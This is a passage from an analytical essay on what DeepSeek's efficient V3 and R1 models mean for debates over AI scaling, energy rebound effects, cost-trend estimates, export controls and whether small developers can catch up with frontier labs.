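Sarah Myers West, one of the three authors, gave a simpler version of the argument in press comments that the AI Now Institute republished. She said that there are many ways to build AI, including more efficient ones, and that it is no accident the industry settled on the most expensive while cloud companies dominated research. Those companies can bear costs that smaller competitors can't. This is a plausible account of their incentives, and the circular flow of money between cloud companies and start-ups supports it. But scaling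 can both benefit a company financially and improve its models. To show that the scientific case for scaling was a pretext, critics would need evidence that spending the money another way would have produced better systems. R1 isn't such evidence, because it came from the same approach.

Brennan and colleagues saw a risk in relying on DeepSeek to argue against scale. In a passage titled "Small (AI) Is Beautiful?", they agreed that many of AI's worst problems come from scale, including its effects on the climate, concentrated markets, and single privacy or security failures that can spread to many users. They understood why campaigners promote smaller models. But Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Google had all released small models by 2024, and DeepSeek gave them another reason to do so by showing that efficiency could be a competitive advantage. Brennan and colleagues called this shared interest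 in small models "only superficial common ground". A company can sell small models to customers who want low prices while building the largest data centres it can and lobbying for power stations to supply them.

They also conceded that scale still determines progress at the frontier, which weakens the technical version of their claim. If the best general-purpose models still require the most computing, scale is optional only for people who don't need those models. But the concession doesn't affect their main argument, which is about goals. They think society should not organise its energy supply and public spending around reaching the frontier, and DeepSeek's results are not evidence for or against that judgment.

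Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, similarly described "two conflicting feelings" about DeepSeek in *Frugal AI* (2026). It confirmed her belief that constraints produce innovation and that American companies, which had few, were not innovating. But DeepSeek had built another large language model, and she did not want "ChatGPT, but with fewer resources". She objects to the product as well as its cost. She thinks nobody can make a chatbot safe because it can take in and produce almost anything, whereas engineers can test a speech-recognition system, since its inputs and outputs are well defined.

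Gebru would rather see small organisations build specific tools and share resources. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, for example, gathers speech data with Māori communities for their own language. Lesan works on Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP on Ghanaian ones. According to Gebru, when Meta announced a translation model covering 200 languages, some potential investors told small organisations like these to close. Her institute calculated that a $400,000 computing cluster would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. A cheap general-purpose model doesn't obviously help this approach, and could harm it if investors take each new chatbot as proof that small language companies are no longer needed.

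### Does efficiency reduce environmental harm?

The environmental claim divided critics more than any other. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben welcomed DeepSeek in *We Interrupt the Ongoing Crisis for a Smidgen of Good News*. Common Dreams republished the essay with a summary saying that a more efficient model challenged the industry's argument that climate action would have to wait because AI needed so much electricity. James Landay, a co-director of the Stanford institute, noted that DeepSeek had cut the computing needed to train and run a model, and that anyone could copy its published methods.

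Other critics expected a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more, which can offset part of the saving or even exceed it. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case, in which more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people use noticeably more when the price falls.

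Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day and each takes one watt-hour of electricity, for a total of 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Engineers then cut the energy per answer to a tenth, and the price falls in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is ε, cutting energy and price by a factor k multiplies use by k^ε and total energy by k^(ε − 1). With k = 10, the results are:

| Elasticity (ε) | Answers per day | Total energy per day |
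|---|---|---|
| 0 (use doesn't change) | 1 million | 100 kWh |
| 0.5 | 3.2 million | 320 kWh |
| 1 | 10 million | 1,000 kWh |
| 1.3 | 20 million | 2,000 kWh |

If the price elasticity of demand is below 1, people use a more efficient chatbot more, but total energy use still falls. If it is above 1, the chatbot uses more electricity in total than the old one did. A rebound in use can therefore still leave a large energy saving, and critics who expect efficiency to backfire need to show that demand is very responsive to price.

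Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argued that AI is already showing this pattern. Nvidia's chips have become more efficient, yet the company shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023. They also described less direct rebounds. For example, people may replace working phones because new AI features run only on recent ones. *Position* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030.

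These figures are consistent with a strong rebound, but they don't prove one. Demand for AI was growing for other reasons, including new products and large investments, and nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold without improving them. The projection also covers all data centres, not just those used for AI.

Luccioni and colleagues acknowledged an important counterexample. Around 2000, analysts predicted that the internet would cause a huge rise in electricity use, but this didn't happen, largely because data centres became much more efficient. That makes it hard to accept the conclusion of a Northumbria University commentary that it is impossible to ensure a more efficient AI industry would use less energy overall.

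Google's figures show how widely trends in energy per prompt and total energy use can differ. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's statement that the energy used for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year. The total would rise only if people sent more than 33 times as many such prompts, or many more of the demanding requests that the median doesn't reflect. Google has nonetheless warned that AI's growing energy demands may make it harder to cut emissions.

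DeepSeek's two models had opposite effects on the energy used per answer, which is roughly the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens. V3 reduced the computation per token, but R1 wrote far more tokens. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce measured the effect of reasoning in 40 open models, as Metz and Bass (2025) reported in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*. With reasoning on, the models used an average of 30 times as much energy to answer 1,000 prompts. A slimmed-down version of R1 used 50 watt-hours with reasoning off and 7,626 with it on, about 150 times as much.

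Even a modest amount of reasoning can therefore outweigh large energy savings elsewhere. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated that total energy use could more than double if a tenth of requests needed long reasoning. It also found that well-known public estimates of energy use were 4 to 20 times too high, and that better models, software and chips could together cut consumption by a factor of 8 to 20. Gains of that size could offset the extra energy used for reasoning, but total use would still depend on how many requests people make.

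V3's low training cost has little bearing on this. Varoquaux and colleagues noted that within a few weeks, a popular chatbot uses more energy answering questions than it took to train. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes a "reinvestment test" for environmental claims, under which a company that reports lower energy per task should also account for what happened to the savings. DeepSeek's training figures can't meet that standard because they don't cover the model's use.

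Technology executives also expected a rebound, and welcomed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, greeted DeepSeek's success with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Northeastern University, 2025) and predicted that cheaper AI would greatly increase demand. Luccioni and colleagues make a similar forecast but regard it as a warning. The forecast undercuts McKibben's hope, because an efficient model weakens the case for new power stations only if total demand doesn't grow enough to require them.

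Luccioni still promotes efficient models, and told Bloomberg that people should choose "the right model for the right task". In a paper with Strubell and Crawford, she adds that whether such choices reduce total harm will depend on business incentives, regulation and social habits. An article in Tech Policy Press used their paper to argue that voluntary pledges won't be enough. Hao had taken a similar position in January 2025, when she called for more investment in efficiency and for legal limits on data centres. The two measures work best together, because without a limit, a data centre's owner can use the savings from efficiency as a reason to expand. Under a fixed electricity allowance, a more efficient model lets the data centre answer more questions.

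## Why did many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson?

Many AI safety researchers admired DeepSeek's engineering but disagreed with Hao and Marcus about what it meant. They thought V3 was about as cheap as a model of its quality should have been by late 2024, and they expected the companies with the most chips to use the same savings to build stronger models. They worried this would mean faster progress at the frontier and more developers close behind it, but disagreed among themselves about how much of either governments could still control.

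### Amodei's explanation

Dario Amodei published the most detailed version of this argument on 29 January 2025, two days after the share sell-off. He started from scaling laws, which he had helped to document while at OpenAI. He illustrated them with a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

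Better methods and better chips shift this curve. If an improvement doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40% for $5 million. Or it can keep spending $10 million and get what $20 million used to buy, which is about 46% in this example. Amodei wrote that companies typically respond by spending more, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He said every leading company regularly finds such improvements, and that most are small but occasionally one makes training about ten times more efficient.

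Occasionally developers also find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mainly scaled up training on text. In 2024 several began adding reinforcement learning, the method behind o1 and R1.

Hao had presented efficiency as an alternative to scaling. On Amodei's account efficiency makes scaling more attractive, since each dollar of training buys more.

### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, so their developers could have matched it with about half the budget. Together, the two factors give a six- to eightfold saving, and Amodei used the top of that range to conclude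 that a V3 costing an eighth as much would be "totally normal".

The interval he used slightly favours his case. He counted the months up to his essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, which he puts at seven to ten months after Sonnet. Over that period, costs falling fourfold a year would drop by a factor of 4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2 to 4^(10/12) ≈ 3.2. Doubling this to allow for V3's lower quality gives an expected reduction by a factor of about 4.5 to 6.3.

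Whether V3 beat that depends on what Sonnet cost, and Amodei said only that it was a few tens of millions of dollars. The table shows how fast efficiency must have improved to produce V3 for $5.6 million under three possible Sonnet costs, using his estimate that V3 was twofold weaker.

| Assumed cost of Sonnet | V3's saving | Saving at equal quality | Implied improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
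| $20 million | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 to 2.7 times |
| $30 million | 5.4 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 to 5.5 times |
| $50 million | 9.0 times | 4.5 times | 6 to 13 times |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 fits the fourfold trend well. At $50 million V3 is clearly ahead of the trend, and at $20 million it is behind. Amodei's conclusion that V3 was on trend at best therefore depends on his judgment of V3's quality and on a cost figure that only Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, can check. If the two models were equally good and Sonnet cost $30 million, the implied improvement would be 7.5 to 18 times a year.

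But others reached Amodei's conclusion too. An analysis in Just Security described V3 and R1 as continuing computing's long history of efficiency gains. The journalist Garrison Lovely spoke to researchers at leading American AI companies, one of whom said DeepSeek's results were "within the improvement range that we'd expect". Lovely noticed that this was awkward for their employers, because if American companies already trained models this efficiently, their much higher prices must have included a large profit, and DeepSeek was now undercutting those prices. V3 could therefore start the price war that Marcus predicted even if it only continued the existing trend in efficiency.

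### How quickly do costs fall?

Amodei's guess agrees with the estimates available when he made it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same month, put the improvement in training efficiency for language models at about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined improvement of about 3.9-fold a year.

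Some later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with a single recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. But they had only three families, and that factor ranged from four to 20 depending on which one they used.

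*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this threefold figure beside one from Amodei and an earlier threefold estimate from Epoch AI. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first figure concerns the price of using models, Epoch AI's concerns the compute for training them, and Amodei's is a guess.

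None of these figures quite fits DeepSeek's position, because DeepSeek was catching up with existing models, which, as Choi had pointed out, costs less than getting there first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, tried to measure this kind of progress. It tracked the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

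Commenters on the full post objected that the rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which they saw as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. Even so, one of the sharpest critics agreed that a threefold rate was too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviewed this research in February 2026. It estimated a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The next table shows the saving that the main estimates imply for the seven to ten months between Sonnet and V3.

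| Estimate | Fall in training cost or compute per year | Expected saving at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 4 times | 2.2 to 3.2 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.8 to 4.5 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.8 to 6.8 times |
| MIRI (median) | 16 times | 5 to 10 times |

At equal quality, V3's saving was 1.8- to 4.5-fold for the range of Sonnet costs considered above. By the newer estimates, that is ordinary or even slightly slow progress, which makes Amodei's case stronger than his own figure did. But those estimates range from twofold to 50-fold, so almost any plausible saving would look normal. They count against the idea that V3 broke the trend, but they don't show exactly where on the trend it fell.

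Research on the causes of these gains is more relevant to the argument about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest gains come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed about six times less compute than an LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger.

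If that pattern holds for the largest models, efficiency isn't a real alternative to scale, because a developer has to spend heavily to get the full saving. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and V3's main run used about three million times as many. Ho also thought better training data explained much of the recent progress.

### The crossover point

Amodei regarded V3 as the real innovation and R1 as much less interesting, since R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and many companies could afford $1 million. So for a while, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending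 on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

He was right that this stage was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's added training at $294,000, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* concluded that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o in mathematics and science without much more training compute.

Amodei's low opinion of R1's novelty is more open to dispute. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his essay, a commenter asked whether he was deliberately underplaying R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without human examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. That suggests the method was not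 entirely new to OpenAI, though Chen didn't specify which ideas he meant.

Amodei's prediction that the crossover would soon end has had mixed results. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. But followers have kept closing the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new approach, then the others work out what it did and catch up. This happened with early scaling, then reasoning, and then agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves).

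In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came third on a leading index of AI capability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* contrasted it with R1. DeepSeek had switched to a new method unusually fast, whereas Moonshot scaled well-known methods effectively, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. The crossover point can't easily explain K3, because Moonshot caught up through scaling, where Amodei expected the biggest spenders to extend their lead.

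In May, about ten weeks before K3 appeared, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). K3's results on general benchmarks don't refute that estimate, but they make a long lead harder to assume.

### Replies to the claim that scaling had failed

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied to Hao's thread that DeepSeek was still scaling, but more efficiently. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that better algorithms and scaling complement each other. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI risk, predicted that anyone who applied DeepSeek's techniques with ten times the compute would get a much better model.

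These replies address Hao's claim that scaling was unnecessary, but not her argument that companies chose it for commercial reasons. Brown worked for one of those companies. OpenAI showed no sign of changing its approach. Chen said it would put compute into both text training and reasoning, and Sam Altman wrote that compute mattered more than ever.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, argued that reasoning models would also increase demand for chips. These models can use extra compute on every answer, and as they improve, companies will want to run many copies at once. The center saw no clear upper limit on how much compute would be worth paying for.

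Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was most unnerved by people who took DeepSeek's success as a sign that AI progress wasn't real. He thought it showed that large improvements were still possible and that competition would speed them up.

### Brundage: no country will have a monopoly

In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Miles Brundage started from the same falling costs but reached a different conclusion about who would benefit. He had worked at OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, an early language model. In his account, building AI that exceeds human abilities takes only scale, meaning millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers.

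Whenever OpenAI reached a new level of performance, other companies matched it within months or at most a few years. They usually paid much less, because they could use methods that researchers around the world had published. Brundage concluded that the United States has no secret technique to protect. He expected superhuman AI to be easier and cheaper to build than most people think, and he expected that no country would monopolise it.

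Amodei was more hopeful about an American lead. He thought that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might have the most powerful AI to themselves for a time, and that lead might become lasting because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. Brundage accepted that this feedback loop could produce dramatically better American models. But he argued that even second place would give China great military and economic power, and that nothing short of a ruinous war could stop its progress entirely.

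Brundage compared R1 to Sputnik, the first satellite, in a narrow sense. Sputnik showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it made a serious effort, and other countries followed. It did not prove that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall. Brundage supported export controls on chips, but also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping advanced systems under human control and setting rules for military AI.

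Much of this disagreement is about whether a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. In the usual model, AI-driven research accelerates without more chips only if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho came to think this acceleration was less likely after seeing how much past progress had depended on larger training runs. If he is right, automated researchers will need more chips as well as more ideas. That makes a runaway lead less likely, as Brundage would hope, but it also supports Amodei's view that who is ahead will depend largely on chips.

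### Bengio and the race

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the first International AI Safety Report. His public comments on DeepSeek were about how others would respond to it. He said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" when he presented the report in Paris in February 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) reported that Bengio had warned that investing in computing power without oversight was dangerous. Hao objected to the same investment mainly for environmental reasons, while Bengio feared that people could lose control of the resulting systems.

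OpenAI's behaviour gave Bengio some grounds for concern. After R1 appeared, Altman said the company would bring some releases forward. It released o3-mini, a new reasoning model, on 31 January and Deep Research, a research tool, three days later. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Deep Research came without a safety report, apparently breaking OpenAI's voluntary commitment. This fits Bengio's account, but OpenAI might have skipped the report even without a new competitor.

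### Does control of computing matter more, or less?

Two of Anthropic's co-founders appeared to disagree about control in the same week. In *Import AI 397*, Jack Clark (2025) focused on the 800,000 worked examples that DeepSeek had used to turn existing Llama and Qwen models into reasoning models. OpenAI had made such examples harder to collect by hiding o1's full reasoning. Now anyone could generate them with R1, so Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot". Two days later, Amodei argued that controls on chip exports mattered even more than they had a week earlier.

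Others in the safety community took Clark's worry further. One forum commentator noted that a distilled version of R1 with only 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks. The commentator reasoned that if capable models can run on ordinary hardware, governments will find it much harder to regulate AI by restricting hardware. Another participant replied that whoever owns the most hardware can still run more copies and have them think for longer. Strong mathematics scores also don't show that a small model has a large model's general abilities.

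Spreading a known skill to existing models, the task Clark described, takes few chips, but Amodei expected that reaching a new level of capability first would take millions of them. Export controls could therefore slow a country's attempt to lead without stopping people from copying what the leaders have already done. The Center for AI Safety supported the controls and said any safety strategy would also have to account for very capable Chinese models.

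Copying is a serious problem for researchers worried about dangerous capabilities, because a capability can do harm even if its owner was the tenth to acquire it. Limits on computing may not slow the efficiency gains that make copying cheap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing used to develop 36 techniques found in Llama 3 and V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a model of the same capability would need only about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters to keep detecting such models.

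## Does efficiency help small developers catch up with large ones?

More efficient training lets small developers reach a given level of performance sooner. It also lets large developers do more with their budgets, so it doesn't automatically narrow the gap between them. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to nine months behind the best American ones, and the lag has been about that long since 2023.

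### The access and performance effects

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, found that methods needing less training data can expose data-rich companies to more competition, but can also favor large companies, which may have more to gain from a better model. If a better recommendation algorithm makes every company's users 5% more active, for instance, the company with the most users gains the most revenue.

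Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, extended this reasoning to spending on computing. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training, and the result is

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the price of chips, and the performance those operations produce depends on the quality of the algorithms. When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also give every developer, including the largest spenders, more performance for a fixed budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

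Suppose a small developer has $10 million to spend on training a model and a large one has $100 million. In Amodei's hypothetical figures, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Now suppose training becomes four times as efficient.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer's score | 40% | 52% |
| Large developer's score | 60% | 72% |
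| Cost of a 60% score | $100 million | $25 million |

A 60% score now costs a quarter as much, so several new companies may be able to afford it. The small and large developers have both improved by 12 points, so the gap between them is still 20 points.

The small developer needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to match the large developer's original score. If efficiency improves fourfold every year and both budgets stay the same, that takes about 20 months. In general, a developer whose rival spends R times as much trails by

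lag = ln R / ln g

where the lag is in years and g is the yearly improvement in efficiency. The lag stays constant as long as R and g do. A small developer can therefore keep matching famous models at a fraction of their original cost without ever getting closer to the leader.

This result assumes that efficiency multiplies everyone's resources by the same factor. Tucker and colleagues also considered gains that work like adding a fixed amount of data, which narrow the relative gap between developers. If one developer has 1,000 examples and another has 1 million, 10,000 extra examples give the first 11 times as much data as before and the second only 1% more.

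### What changes the gap

Released weights are the clearest example of large developers helping small ones. R1's release helped university laboratories far more than OpenAI, which already had o1. Pilz and colleagues' basic model covers only capabilities that developers train for themselves, so they discuss released weights as an exception. Small organisations that use released weights depend on larger ones to keep releasing them, and companies often change their minds about doing so. Epoch AI notes that Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, whereas Meta, once the best-known advocate of open weights, moved towards closed models and then said it would eventually release open versions.

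The gap also narrows when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a thousand times as much on the task gains almost nothing. A ceiling can also be practical. A larger vocabulary doesn't make a voice-controlled device more useful if the device only has to understand a fixed list of commands. Pilz and colleagues caution that a tiny advantage can still be valuable when customers only want to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit.

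Unequal access to new methods usually favours the leading developers. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta also design chips that their own staff can use early and at lower cost. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its methods, so companies with far more hardware could adopt them without revealing anything in return.

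Budgets don't stay constant either. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest spenders. In the example above, if the large developer doubles its budget when the efficiency gain arrives, its score rises to 78% and the gap widens from 20 points to 26.

### Do small budgets eventually catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns will eventually make the leaders' extra spending nearly worthless. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. They took the loss from a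 published scaling law:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, so the difference between the two developers' losses has to shrink as both approach that limit. The table applies the paper's formula, with its starting point of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

| Years | Small developer's budget | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
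| 3 | $1,000 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By year ten, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

Gundlach and colleagues had limited real data to test this. On a broad knowledge test, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models at any price, which supports convergence for people who use models. To test convergence for people who train models, the researchers had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute. The gap there seemed to be constant or growing, but they called the results inconclusive.

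They also doubted that their model would hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Its ceiling comes from predicting a fixed body of human text, and an AI system that learns by trial and error can go beyond that text. This is a serious limitation, because R1 owed its reasoning to reinforcement learning.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, found that the answer depends on the choice of measure. It proved that the scores of small and large developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never lowers the score and the small developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. With no upper limit, the scores generally converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the extremely slow log(log C). Many common measures grow faster than that.

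They gave the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to make as few mistakes as possible between checks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so cheap models will eventually be nearly as good for this engineer as expensive ones. The other engineer wants to give the agent the longest task it can finish fairly reliably, and task length has no obvious limit. If the best model can handle four-hour tasks and a cheaper one can handle one-hour tasks, a tenfold improvement in both raises those limits to 40 hours and 10 hours. The difference grows from three hours to 30, even though both models may now be almost perfect on one-hour tasks.

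Chess programs show both patterns. A program running on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so nobody needs a supercomputer to defeat a human player. In a match between two programs, the stronger one still has an advantage.

### Who gains from better algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that algorithmic progress multiplies the efficiency of small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the same three researchers wrote with four others, casts doubt on this by finding that the largest gains grow with scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the source of that gain, the seven researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer. Together, the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference.

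They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Extrapolating from these runs to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- Better balancing of model size against training data contributed 3.7.
- All the other improvements they counted contributed 2.6.

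The first two depend on scale. The researchers measured shares logarithmically because the factors multiply, and those two account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, the whole gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for developers working at the larger scale.

These numbers are extrapolated and leave out improvements in training data. The finding matters much less for DeepSeek than for someone with $1,000, because DeepSeek already used a transformer and V3's main run used about 250 times as many operations as the study's 2023 budget. DeepSeek was small compared with OpenAI but large enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale. Students, most academic laboratories and very small companies miss out on those benefits.

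The two papers are compatible if convergence is slow. As an extreme case, suppose the $1,000 developer's algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year and the leader's 2.1-fold. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gap in loss still falls eventually, but it peaks at 0.39 after five years instead of 0.20 after three. Fogelson and colleagues also conclude that progress favouring large runs doesn't prevent convergence on scores with an upper limit. But small developers might take a long time to catch up, and the field could change completely before they do.

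### Can ingenuity make up for a tenfold gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete with them. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI judged strategies by whether they help the poorer company more than the richer one, because a strategy that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

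Small developers seem unlikely to catch up by inventing better methods. Scarcity pushes companies to take risks on unusual designs, and it helped produce DeepSeek's latent attention, which works well. A failed experiment also costs less when training runs are small. But researchers need a lot of computing to find out whether an idea works at scale, and richer companies can run more experiments. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Transformers, scaling laws for language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

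Imitation works better for catching up, because knowing that something is possible saves a lot of searching. Within seven months, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, using about half as much computing. Their version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where the original scored 90%. But leaders can also copy from their followers, and even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

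Epoch AI thought that training on the outputs of leading companies' models could narrow the gap severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't catch up at the frontier, though it said its evidence was limited. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion.

A follower can stay close to the leader without catching up. Suppose both increase their training compute fivefold a year, as the largest developers have, and algorithms improve between threefold and tenfold a year. Effective compute then grows 15- to 50-fold a year. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute (R = 10), the lag formula gives a lag of seven to ten months. That range includes the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, whose lags have varied from four to 14 months. A constant tenfold disadvantage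 alone could explain most of this record, so the small lag doesn't show that DeepSeek and its peers have overcome their shortage of compute.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, though it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested (CAISI, 2026).

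CAISI scored models in much the same way as examiners compare students who have taken different tests. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's researchers estimated model ability and task difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On their ability scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

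The two models are much closer on some tests than that suggests.

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% |
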